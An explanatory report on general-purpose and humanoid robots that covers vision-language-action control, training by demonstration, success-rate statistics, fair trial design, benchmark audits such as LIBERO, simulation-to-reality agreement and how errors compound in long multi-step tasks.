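# General-purpose and humanoid robots: measuring their progress and forecasting their deployment

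## What a general-purpose robot is and what can be measured

A general-purpose robot is a machine meant to do many different physical jobs under one learned control system, whereas an ordinary industrial robot needs a new program for each job. A humanoid robot has roughly the shape of a person, usually with two arms and two legs. The first term describes what a machine can do and the second describes its body, though news reports often treat them as the same thing. Research on learned control has moved fast since December 2022, when Google's RT-1 learned more than 700 tasks from about 130,000 recordings of real robots. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey by Kadam and Parsa (2026), uses RT-1 as a starting point. Four years later, robots fold laundry in a few homes and commercial laundries, and humanoids run and dance in front of large audiences. It is harder to tell how much useful work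 they can do, partly because public claims mix up quantities that need to be measured separately.

### From the welding arm to the household robot

Most factory robots repeat movements programmed in advance. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of an arm made by FANUC that welds the same joint on thousands of car frames. Engineers set the arm's path in advance and make sure every frame arrives in the same place. If a frame arrived ten centimetres out of position, an arm without a camera would miss the joint.

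A narrow autonomous robot senses its surroundings and plans its own movements, but only for one kind of job. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks goods from warehouse storage and adjusts its grip to each item, such as a book or a bag of sweets. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers by itself once an employee has moved it into position.

A general-purpose robot would handle tables, boxes and laundry with the same control program. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a step in that direction, a single model from the company Physical Intelligence that made espresso, folded laundry, built boxes, peeled vegetables and changed a bin bag without extra training for any of these tasks. These are still a small part of what a cleaner does in a week. Generality is a matter of degree, so calling a robot general-purpose means little without saying which tasks, objects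 and places that covers.

"Physical AI" is a looser label. The Bank of America Institute uses it for systems that combine sensors and computer vision with AI models that learn, rather than having every action explicitly programmed. A warehouse robot that only picks items can fit this description as well as a household robot can, so the label doesn't show that a robot can do many different tasks.

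A general-purpose robot does not need a human shape. The robots in the π0.7 experiments were single arms, pairs of arms at a table and arms on a mobile base, all with simple two-finger grippers. Rivière and Denain judge that the humanoid form is rarely the best one for industrial jobs. A humanoid body also does not give a robot general skill. In 2026 a robot in Beijing ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any person has, but running and dancing are in one respect easy for a machine because, as a robotics executive told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), "the floor doesn't do anything." Most physical work consists of handling things like pillows, bags of crisps and glasses of water, which each behave differently in the hand.

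A reasonable argument for the human form is that homes and workplaces have stairs, shelves and door handles at human height. But most legged humanoids must balance actively and will fall if their motors stop, whereas a wheeled base stays upright but cannot climb stairs. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks expects that in fifteen years there will be many "humanoid" robots that look like neither today's humanoids nor people.

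### One control cycle, step by step

The program that turns camera images, joint readings and an instruction into movements is a robot policy. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy built on a model that has already learned from images and text, mostly from the web. In a slightly simplified form of Kadam and Parsa's notation, the policy is

π(A | I, ℓ, q), with A = (a₁, a₂, …, a_H).

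Here I stands for the camera images, ℓ for the instruction in words and q for the current positions of the robot's joints. The output A is an "action chunk", a short sequence of H movement commands. The policy assigns a probability to each possible chunk, and the robot carries out one drawn from the likely ones.

In π0.7 a cycle runs like this when the job is to peel vegetables:

1. Up to four cameras supply images: one in front, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the rear. The model can also take in up to six earlier frames from each camera, one second apart. Sensors supply the joint positions.
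2. The text input names the task ("peel vegetables") and the next part of it ("pick up the peeler"). A second model or a human supervisor supplies that next part. The input can also include a computer-generated picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.
3. The network, with about five billion parameters, outputs a chunk of 50 commands. Most of the robots in the study carry out 50 commands a second, so the chunk covers one second of movement.
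4. A simple controller drives the motors towards each commanded position. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. Then fresh images go in and a new chunk replaces the rest of the old one.

Replacing each chunk early matters because the carrot may have rolled, but the robot would have to freeze while the network computed the next chunk. An earlier model from the same company, π0, needed 73 milliseconds per chunk on a single desktop graphics card. The usual remedy is to compute the next chunk while the current one is still running, and to hold fixed the commands that the robot will already have carried out by the time the new chunk is ready. A five-minute job takes between 600 and 1,000 of these cycles. Each cycle outputs only movement commands, so a person or a separate program has to judge whether the carrot is peeled, and every success figure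 depends on how they do it.

VLAs are the most common design for this kind of work but no longer clearly the best. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that two general language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, ranked first and second in the company's index of robot policies in November, ahead of every architecture built for robot control, though robots controlled this way are still slow. Anthropic, which makes Claude, got a different result when it tested language models on robot arms. The models did far better when a VLA produced the movements than when they controlled the arm directly, but a VLA supervised by a language model did worse than the VLA alone. Supervision by earlier language models lost most of the benefit of the VLA, while the best current ones closed most of the gap, and the strongest helped on tasks that the VLA could not do by itself.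 The two companies' results may differ because of the models or the tasks, so they don't establish which design is better.

### How a robot learns to turn a sock inside out

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 household and handling challenges for robots. Within four months, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them, including turning a sock inside out.

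In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from a large and varied body of data. π0, for example, learned from about 10,000 hours of recordings from several kinds of robot doing many tasks. *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends mixed collections of this sort because the variety helps a model adapt to new robots and tasks.

Next, a person controls the robot's arms from a distance (teleoperation) and turns one sock after another while the system records the images, joint positions and commands. Each recording is called a demonstration. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says a task usually takes hundreds of demonstrations. The sock task took 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours of data.

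Fine-tuning is the shorter round of training on those recordings. It adjusts the model until its output for the recorded images and joint positions is close to the operator's commands. Formally, it raises the average of log π(A | I, ℓ, q) over the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues note that data from the robot that will do the job suits this stage best. Physical Intelligence now sells fine-tuning as a service. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) invites developers to upload data, fine-tune a model and run it on their own robots.

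Parts of this recipe are changing. Demonstrations can be collected without a robot. The American company Sunday uses a sensor glove that costs about $200, worn by volunteers as they do chores, and its robot then practises on its own, as described in IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026). Failed attempts can also be used for training. Ai and colleagues included them in the data for π0.7, labelled each attempt with a quality score from 1 to 5, and always request a 5 when running the model. The same model folded a T-shirt on a pair of heavy industrial arms for which it had no laundry recordings, and did as well as expert operators did on their first attempts with those arms. When a company announces a new skill, it is therefore useful to know how much task-specific data the robot was trained on. Learning to handle socks from eight hours of sock recordings is a very different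 achievement from doing it with none, even if the videos look alike.

### Capability, reliability and deployment

Capability means a robot can do a task at least sometimes, and one genuine success is enough to prove it. Reliability is how often the robot succeeds without help. The standard measure is the success rate, which is the share of trials in which the robot completes the whole task. A trial is one attempt from a set starting position. Deployment is the number of robots doing regular useful work for someone outside the laboratory. It is smaller than the number of robots shipped, since a buyer may want a robot only for research.

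Laundry shows how widely these can differ. Rivière and Denain collected figures for Physical Intelligence and for DYNA Robotics, which folds laundry for commercial customers. More recently, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reported results for Figure's humanoids, *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) covered Sunday's wheeled robot Memo, and *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια* (Nikitas, 2026) covered the French firm Gobano Robotics. The companies themselves reported all the success figures.

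| Company | What the robot handled | Reliability figure | Where it worked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | T-shirts, shorts, towels, jeans, buttoned shirts | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Demonstrations, including a new home | Rivière and Denain |
| DYNA Robotics | Napkins and towels | 99.4% over 850 napkins in 24 hours | Ten commercial clients, 200,000 towels in three months | Rivière and Denain |
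| Gobano Robotics | Towels | 99.5%, with 18 hours free of human help | An industrial laundry | Nikitas |
| Sunday | 1,860 household garments | No teleoperation for 99.8% of task time | 20 homes, over several weeks | 周 |
| Figure | Tidying, folding towels, making beds | 56% of whole tasks | Trials in 30 unfamiliar homes | Salvador |

Physical Intelligence's robot is more capable than the machines DYNA has deployed, which handle only flat, uniform cloth, but it is less reliable. It fails on about one T-shirt in 20 (a 95% success rate) and one pair of jeans in four (75%), while DYNA's robot failed on about one napkin in 170. A machine like DYNA's can support a laundry business but can't handle a household's mixed basket.

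Sunday's Memo comes closest to doing well on both, since it folded ordinary clothes in homes it had never seen. But one commenter asked whether it could do anything besides fold, and its deployment is tiny, with 121 folding sessions in 20 households from a waiting list.

The percentages in the table measure different things. DYNA's is a share of napkins and Figure's is a share of whole tasks. Sunday's 99.8% is the share of time that nobody was steering Memo, so a shirt it folded badly in that time would still count towards the figure. In July Sunday had separately claimed a folding success rate above 99% in unfamiliar homes, which is the better figure to compare with DYNA's. Figure's 56% is low by comparison, but it covers three kinds of chore, and a model without Figure's data on human behaviour scored only 9%.

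### What to ask of a demonstration video

Most people see these robots on video. An honest video can establish capability, but it provides little evidence of reliability unless it is long and uncut, and almost no evidence of deployment. Five questions help determine what a clip proves.

1. Is the robot working by itself? At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus humanoids served drinks to guests, and Understanding AI concludes that people were almost certainly controlling them remotely. Makers often leave the point open. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a count by a small website, covered ten makers' videos: three came with a statement that the robot was autonomous, one with a partial label and five with none, and the site could not check the last. Ackerman, in *Tips for Making a Good Robot Video*, advises researchers to state any help the robot gets on the video itself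 and not in the description or captions.

2. What is the playback speed? Gizmodo's *Tesla Makes 'Autonomous' Robot Look Cooler With Sped-Up Video* describes an Optimus clip that ran at 2, 8 and 10 times real speed at different points, with the figure in a corner of the screen. Thirty seconds of footage at ten times real speed is five minutes of work. To compare the robot with a person, a viewer has to convert to real time and then time a person on the same job.

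3. Are there cuts? A cut can hide a dropped shirt or a person putting the scene back in order. Figure once released an uncut hour of a humanoid sorting packages, and it was more informative than a polished clip for exactly that reason: Rivière and Denain could see that the robot sometimes struggled and recovered, and could estimate that it was about four times slower than an average worker.

4. How many attempts did it take? Sunday's chief executive, Tony Zhao, complains that viewers of robot demonstrations usually have no way to know. The arithmetic favours the film-maker. A policy that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of producing at least one clean take in ten tries. Physical Intelligence, to its credit, published the average success rate for its versions of Holson's challenges, which was 52%.

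5. Was the setting new to the robot? In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, grants that a robot may be able to pour a glass of wine and asks whether it can do so from any bottle into any glass. The room, the objects and the task can each be new or familiar, and a clip rarely makes clear which. At a pharmaceutical warehouse in China, Understanding AI watched a robot from the company Galbot take boxes off a shelf one after another. It looked like a general skill, but Galbot had to train the robot again for every new product, a matter of about five minutes each time.

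## Running trials and checking what a success rate proves

Measuring a success rate requires running a planned series of trials and counting every one, including those that would be left out of a video. How much the rate proves depends on how evaluators ran the trials, how many they ran and how closely the test resembles the work a buyer needs.

### How to run a fair trial

Evaluators should first write down what counts as success. "Set the breakfast table" could mean that everything is on the tray, or also that the cups are upright and the cereal is in the bowl. They also need a rule for ending a trial. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025), a Toyota Research Institute study, shows that this rule can change the result. Operators ended real-robot trials only when the robot had succeeded, become dangerous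 or stopped making progress, while simulated trials ended at a fixed time limit. To the team's surprise, the policies turned a mug upright more often in reality than in simulation. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the real trials, the real success rate was similarly low.

Every policy in a comparison should also be tested from the same starting positions, because moving a cup a few centimetres can turn a success into a failure. The Toyota operators watched a live camera image with the required scene laid over it and moved the objects until the two matched. Matching was hardest with cloth, food and anything the robot had already cut up.

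The team ran its real-world trials in bundles, each with one starting position and one trial per policy in random order. The operator did not know which policy was running. The random order spreads changes such as fading daylight evenly over the policies. Blinding matters because an operator who hopes for a certain result may give one policy an extra minute or a generous score. Afterwards, a separate group rescored about 27% of the nearly 2,700 real-world trials and disagreed with 2.3% of the success verdicts. Errors at that rate hardly affect a comparison of 40% with 70%, but they would make a claim of 99% reliability meaningless.

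Few laboratories have Toyota's nine robot stations, but they can do much of this cheaply. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a kit that costs about $1,050 and includes a small robot arm, two cameras, a set of objects and a photographer's light box to keep the lighting constant. It comes with 90 fixed test scenes, which users rebuild with the same overlay method. Each policy attempts each task 15 times, three times in each of five scenes. The scenes are easy to reproduce, but 15 trials are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Nine successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 80%.

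### What the Toyota study found

In the study, researchers tested whether pretraining on many tasks makes a policy better at a particular one. They pretrained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned them on single tasks, and compared them with policies trained from scratch on each task alone. All the policies controlled a pair of robot arms at a table. The eight real tasks ranged from putting a kiwi in the centre of the table to coring and slicing an apple, which can take three minutes. In each set of conditions, the researchers tested each policy 50 times per real task and 200 times per simulated task, for a total of about 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

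When the team pooled the tasks, the fine-tuned policies beat those trained from scratch, both in simulation and on real robots. On single tasks, the advantage was often too small to detect. Under familiar conditions, the fine-tuned policy was clearly better on only 3 of 16 simulated tasks that were also in the pretraining data, but this rose to 10 when the team changed things like the lighting, textures and camera positions. Pretraining therefore helped most when conditions differed from the training data, as they nearly always do outside a laboratory.

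Pretraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed, by a factor of three to five in the harder settings. For setting a breakfast table, fine-tuning on 15% of the demonstrations produced a better policy than training from scratch on all of them. That comparison used a partial-credit score, the share of steps completed. The policy trained from scratch never finished the whole task, so its success rate was zero regardless of how many steps it completed.

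Pretraining was less useful without fine-tuning. In simulation, policies that were only pretrained did about as well as those trained from scratch, and on real robots in familiar conditions they did worse. But one fine-tuned policy, told to turn a cup upside down in simulation, failed to move at all in 89 of 200 trials, a fault that an average over many tasks would hide.

The team acknowledges that it trained each policy only once, so its statistics do not account for variation between training runs. It also reports that, after the real trials, it discovered a coding error that had scaled some of the pretraining data wrongly. Repeating those trials would have cost too much, so the team measured the error's effect in simulation, where it made little difference in familiar conditions but worsened performance somewhat in changed ones. The team also found that decisions about data scaling often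 matter more than the design of the model, which casts doubt on papers that credit their gains to a new design.

Barreiros and colleagues could see many of the effects in their study only because they ran far more trials than is usual, and they see a significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring noise. They have released the individual trial outcomes as *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models* (2026), so other researchers can check the analysis.

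### How many trials are enough

A success rate from a few trials is an estimate of the rate the robot would reach over a very long run. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of long-run rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. A good method for small numbers of trials is the Wilson interval, which Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) use in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, a study of robot benchmarks described below. For an observed success rate p in n trials,

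centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 6 successes in 10 trials, p is 0.6 and n is 10. The centre comes out at 0.572 and the half-width at 0.260, so the interval runs from 31% to 83%. A robot with this result might fail two times in three or succeed four times in five.

| Successes | Trials | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
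|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 30 | 50 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| 120 | 200 | 60% | 53% to 67% |
| 23 | 180 | 13% | 9% to 18% |

On the Toyota project's web page, Barreiros and colleagues note that 50 trials usually give an interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide around the success rate, so only very large differences between policies show up reliably. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many trials.

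Comparing two policies is harder still, because both success rates are uncertain. Suppose one policy succeeds in 6 of 10 trials and another in 8 of 10. At 95% confidence, Newcombe's method, which combines two Wilson intervals, puts the second policy anywhere from 19 percentage points worse to 52 points better.

The formula assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, which may not hold for the last row of the table. Suppose the 180 trials were ten attempts at each of 18 tasks. A policy that succeeds about one time in eight on every task would succeed around 23 times in total. So would a policy that succeeds in 23 of 30 trials on three tasks and never completes the other fifteen. The second policy is far better for a buyer who needs one of those three tasks. The interval of 9% to 18% is still fair for the average over these 18 tasks, and if anything slightly too wide. It is much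 too narrow as a prediction for a nineteenth task, so evaluators should publish the results for each task.

Establishing high reliability takes many trials. If a robot's true success rate is 99%, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. After about 300 successes in a row, an evaluator can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the robot is at least 99% reliable. If the robot fails once, the evaluator needs about 470 trials to make the same claim. Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. At three minutes each, like slicing the apple, those trials would take 150 hours of robot time, not counting the work of resetting the scene.

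DYNA's napkin-folding robot succeeded on 99.4% of 850 napkins, which means about five failures. The Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 98.6% to 99.7%, so its long-run failure rate could be as high as one napkin in 73 or as low as one in 400. That range assumes independent trials, but the same machine folded all 850 napkins in a single day, with the same lighting, cloth and state of repair.

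### High scores without reading the instruction

Because real trials are slow, most comparisons between policies take place in simulation, on benchmarks with fixed tasks, starting positions and scoring rules. The most popular is LIBERO, which has four suites of ten tabletop tasks. In March 2026, 79 new papers reported results on it. CALVIN tests policies on chains of five instructions and counts how many they complete. SimplerEnv simulates two real robot setups. RoboCasa has kitchen tasks with varied scenes and objects, and RoboTwin 2.0 has tasks for two arms with varied backgrounds, lighting and clutter.

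Jiang and colleagues examined all five in June 2026 to see whether a high score is good evidence of general skill at handling objects. They tested four ways in which it might not be.

The first test looked for shortcuts by checking whether a model could score well on LIBERO without understanding language or training on a lot of robot data. LIBERO gives each task as a written instruction, and large pretrained models top its ranking. The team built a deliberately simple model with 0.09 billion parameters, no robot pretraining and no way of reading text. Because LIBERO's instructions come from a fixed public list, the team could replace each one with a code, and the model could memorize which task went with which code.

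| Benchmark | Simple model | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, three versions | 3.1 to 3.9 tasks of 5 | 4.5 to 4.8 tasks of 5 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, varied scenes | 59.4% | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv | 0.0% | 97.9% |

The simple model came within a percentage point of the record on three of the four LIBERO suites. It fell well short on the other benchmarks, including SimplerEnv, where the team did give it the text of the instruction because there was no fixed list of instructions to replace. The LIBERO figures slightly overstate the model's performance, because the team trained it separately for each suite and reported the best of several saved versions. Using the final version for each suite lowers its LIBERO average from 97.6%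 to 95.1%. LIBERO's rules allow this selection, so other entrants could have done the same.

The large models with the top LIBERO scores may still be skilled despite this result. Jiang and colleagues compare the benchmark to a written driving test that people can pass by memorising the answers. Some who pass are good drivers, but an examiner can't tell which ones from the pass alone.

### Records that may be luck

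The next test measured how many claimed records are real improvements. A gain is statistically significant at the 5% level if a gap at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time when the new policy is no better than the old one. When two policies start from the same positions, only the trials where one succeeds and the other fails give evidence about which is better. Most papers publish only an average, so readers cannot see how many such trials there were.

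Jiang and colleagues worked out when two published averages are enough to determine whether a gain is statistically significant. They considered every set of trial results that would produce those averages. If all of the sets pass the significance test, the gain is provably significant, and if none does, it cannot be significant. If only some pass, the averages are not enough to tell.

If the previous record on a 500-trial LIBERO suite is 98.0%, or 490 successes, then under the audit's formulas a new policy with 492 successes can never show a significant gain, while one with 497 or more always does. From 493 to 496 successes, a gain of 0.6 to 1.2 points, significance depends on the results of individual trials, which are unpublished. Because scores are already so near 100%, most new records on LIBERO have to be gains in or below this range.

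Only 19.8% of the record claims on LIBERO were provably significant, compared with 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. The other 80% of LIBERO records could still be real, since many might pass if researchers released the individual results. The shares are higher on RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 partly because fewer papers report scores on them, so the scores lie further apart.

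### Scores that fall when the blocks move

A policy can also fit a benchmark too closely. In CALVIN's training data the blocks on the table start in many positions, but the official test always uses the same ones. When the blocks started in new positions drawn from the training range, with nothing else changed, the policy X-VLA fell from an average of 4.17 completed tasks out of five to 3.14, and the share of five-task chains it completed in full fell from 71% to 46%. Two older policies, GR-1 and RoboFlamingo, dropped by 0.75 and 0.50 tasks. X-VLA, the strongest of the three, lost the most, though the ranking did not change.

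SimplerEnv had a similar weakness. In one of its tasks, the robot must stack a green block on a yellow one. X-VLA's success rate fell from 60% to 31% when the blocks started on supporting blocks instead of on the table. When the instruction was reversed to yellow on green, the success rate of CogACT, a weaker policy, fell from 21% to 10%, while X-VLA's drop was small enough to be chance. Stacked blocks and both colour orders appear in the training data about as often as the official conditions do, so neither change tested the policies on unfamiliar conditions.

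The team tested a simpler explanation, that the policies had memorised the exact test cases. It drew new starting positions for LIBERO from the same narrow range as the official ones and ran 10,000 trials per policy. Success rates changed by less than one point. On CALVIN, new sequences of instructions changed the result by at most 0.11 tasks. The policies had adapted to the test's narrow range rather than its particular cases, so benchmark designers cannot solve the problem just by drawing new cases from the same range.

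### Training right beside the test

The last test concerned the source of the training data. Researchers normally train for SimplerEnv on recordings of a real robot and then test in simulation, so a high score looks like evidence that a policy can cope with a large change of setting. Because the benchmark places no limits on training data, the team could instead write a script that did the four test tasks inside the simulator. They recorded 120 demonstrations of each task, with the objects starting within about 2.5 millimetres of the official positions.

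Four policies, one per task and each with 22 million parameters, succeeded in 91 of 96 official trials. X-VLA, which has 900 million parameters and broad pretraining, had succeeded in 92 of 96. The team adjusted its demonstrations specifically to produce a high score, and it does not claim that its policies are as good as X-VLA. Its point is that you can't tell from the score whether a policy copes with a new setting or was trained in the test room.

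Jiang and colleagues still recommend the benchmarks for finding bugs and for comparing a laboratory's new model with its earlier ones. RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 came out better than the three more popular benchmarks, so a large gain on RoboTwin 2.0 is better evidence of progress than one more point on LIBERO. However, the team could run the overfitting test on only a few policies, because most developers do not release both their model and their testing code.

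### LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-Pro and changes beyond the training data

Two other projects, LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Pro, had already shown that high LIBERO scores fall when the scenes and instructions change. Their tests take the policy outside the range of its training data, so a low score may only mean that it generalises poorly. The audit's changes to CALVIN and SimplerEnv stayed inside that range, so poor generalisation beyond the training data can't explain a low score there. Both results matter to a buyer, but only the audit's kind of test shows that the original score was inflated.

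Altered tests can have faults of their own. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) found that 84.7% of the 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus had stray software settings at the end of the instruction, such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Removing this text barely affected eight of the ten models they tested, but one version of the SmolVLA model went from 7.3% to 59.0% success on the Object suite. A reader of the original score would have blamed the new camera angles or lighting for failures that the extra text had caused.

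The same team ran a cleaner test of moved objects. In six of the ten LIBERO-Object tasks, the target object is in the same place in all 50 official starts. The researchers moved it 4 to 12 centimetres and kept only the positions where a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time, as evidence that the task was still possible. X-VLA and π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, had official scores of 97.8% and 98.2%, but in the new positions X-VLA succeeded 22.1% of the time and π0.5 89.5%.

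Fine-tuning could make this worse without changing the official score. On one task, further training of π0.5 left its official score at 100% but cut its success in the new positions from 93.3% to 34.7%. The length of the action chunk also mattered. With its published settings, π0.5 carries out 50 commands before it takes a new observation. When the researchers reduced this to 10, without changing the model itself, its official score rose from 85.7% to 98.2% and its score in the new positions from 40.2% to 89.5%. A published success rate should therefore include the settings used, and a comparison between two models may hold only for those settings.

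### How well simulated rankings predict real ones

A simulated score would still be useful if the policy that wins in simulation also wins on real robots. Researchers measure this agreement in three ways. Pearson correlation measures how closely simulated and real scores follow a straight line. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the policies, and is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Mean maximum rank violation, which *SimFoundry* (2026) defines along with Pearson correlation, measures how serious the ranking mistakes are. For each policy, it takes the largest real gap between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps over all policies. If there are only two policies, with real success rates of 60% and 50%, and the simulator reverses them, the violation is 0.10.

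*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing simulators using the same five policies and nine tabletop tasks. The policies attempted the tasks in simulation and on a real arm, with changes to the camera image, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the simulated and real rankings. SIMPLER is another name for SimplerEnv.

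| Simulator | Image | Layout | Wording | Objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The averages hide differences between test conditions. When the wording changed, VLA-Arena ranked the policies in exactly their real-world order, but when the image changed, it ranked GR00T N1.7, the best policy in reality, fourth. REALM, the most realistic-looking of the three simulators, was the most consistent. Briefly fine-tuning the policies on data from REALM raised its average from 0.70 to 0.88, but too much fine-tuning can undo the benefit because the policies start to repeat fixed movements.

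These numbers are uncertain. With only five policies, two unrelated rankings would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The real ranking is also based on only five trials for each policy, task and type of change. Pooling all nine tasks gives 45 trials per policy for each type of change, which still leaves an interval nearly 30 points wide, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in the real ranking. *H2RBench* (2026) ranked only four methods per task, and pooled its tasks because rankings of so few methods were unstable. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) could check its simulator against reality on only one task with three policies, which is too little to support any general claim.

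Papers on newer simulators report much closer agreement with real trials. Some of these simulators are video models that generate what the robot's cameras would see after each movement. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight policies this way and compared the results with RoboArena, a ranking based on real robots. The Spearman correlation was 0.97, and the evaluation took 100 hours on a single high-end chip. Agreement improved as the number of trials grew. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) also used a video model to rank eight versions of a Google policy accurately. But in both cases the developers were testing their own simulator, and the independent comparison of older simulators gave lower figures. A ranking is also easier to reproduce when the policies differ widely in skill, whereas buyers most need help choosing between policies that perform similarly.

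A simulator can rank policies correctly and still be wrong about how often they succeed. The Google simulator predicted success rates below the real ones. In *DREAM* (2026), which rebuilt two real tasks in simulation, simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points too low, although the comparison between policies was still accurate. Simulated success can also be too high, as in the SimplerEnv and LIBERO cases where a small change cut a high score by half or more. A developer can reasonably use simulation to choose which of several policies to try first, but measuring how often that policy fails at a particular job still requires a few hundred runs on the real robot.

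## Testing long tasks with many steps

A few hundred trials can show how reliably a robot folds a napkin, but clearing a kitchen takes dozens of such actions, and one failure can spoil the whole job. Researchers call jobs with many dependent steps long-horizon tasks. Robots usually complete far fewer of these tasks than their success on single steps would suggest.

### How small errors add up

If a task has n steps and a robot succeeds at each one with probability p, regardless of how the other steps went, its chance of completing the whole task is pⁿ. With 20 steps at 95% each, that chance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so a robot that looks reliable at every step fails the task nearly two times in three. To complete the task 90% of the time, it would need a success rate per step of 0.9^(1/20), or about 99.5%, which means cutting its failures from one step in 20 to about one in 190.

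Retrying failed steps is a much easier way to reach a high completion rate. If the robot notices every failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success, a step fails only when both attempts fail. At 95% success per attempt, that happens 0.05² = 0.25% of the time, so the chance of completing a 20-step task is 0.9975²⁰, or about 95%.

| Success per attempt | 20 steps, no retries | 20 steps, one retry each |
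|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 99.95% |

The last column assumes the robot notices every mistake. If it notices only half of them, the figure for a 95% success rate per attempt drops from 95% to 59%.

### Why real steps affect one another

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can underestimate or overestimate success on the whole task, because steps are rarely independent. If a robot fails at every step in the 5% of trials where the lighting is bad and succeeds at every step in the rest, its success rate is 95% both per step and on whole tasks, which is higher than the product. The product can be too high when one step makes the next harder. For example, a robot may leave a mug too near the edge of a shelf, which counts as a success, and then have to reach past it in a way that no demonstration covered.

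*LADDER* (2026) measures how success rates fall as tasks get longer, mostly in simulation, using tasks of 1 to 10 pick-and-place actions. The longer tasks add actions to the shorter ones but keep the objects the same size, so grasping them does not get harder. Learned policies completed 85.4% of the tasks with one action, 26.9% of those with two and none of those with five. If each action had succeeded independently at the one-action rate, the policies would have completed about 73% of the tasks with two actions and 45% of those with five.

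The policies failed partly because they received the whole list of actions at once, after learning mainly from demonstrations of a single placement. The researchers then had a vision-language model split the list into single actions, check the camera image after each attempt and trigger a retry if the attempt had failed. This raised success to 58.4% on tasks with two actions, but only to 8.3% on tasks with five.

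Perfect checking would not have helped much more. In one setup, the simulator reported whether each action had succeeded and the policy could keep retrying until time ran out, yet it completed only 11.1% of the five-action tasks. If retries were independent, one retry per step would have been enough to complete about 90% of them. In practice, a policy that could not reach an object often kept failing, and half of the failed trials made no progress after the first 28% of the allowed time. Length does not explain the whole drop, because some of the longer tasks, such as moving an object through several containers in turn, were also harder for other reasons.

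The best system in the study used GPT-6 Astra, rather than a learned robot policy, to choose from ready-made movements and check the result before choosing again. It completed 62.0% of trials across all lengths. The simulator supplied exact distances and paused while the model was computing, advantages that a real robot would lack. On a real arm, the learned policy's success rate fell from 66.7% on single actions to 1.2% on longer tasks.

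A robot also needs to remember what it has done. If its job is to wipe a plate three times, the plate may look the same after the second wipe as after the third, so a policy that uses only the current image can't reliably stop after the third. *RoboSPA* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2026) tested four policies on simulated tasks at five levels of difficulty, with 100 trials at each level. From the easiest level to the hardest, π0.5 fell from 80.3% to 65.0% on tasks that repeat an action a set number of times, and from 77.4% to 12.0% on tasks with a fixed order. On tasks that require recalling earlier information, it fell from 54.0% to zero, and the other three policies also scored zero at the hardest level. The training data covered all five levels, so the longer sequences were not new to the policies.

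### How BEHAVIOR-1K scores a household chore

BEHAVIOR-1K is a collection of 1,000 simulated household activities developed at Stanford University. Its creators chose the activities based on a survey of what people wanted robots to do for them. Bai, Chao and colleagues, an NVIDIA team that entered the first contest based on the collection, describe its tasks as the everyday chores people most want help with. The tasks include tidying, cooking, cleaning and installing things.

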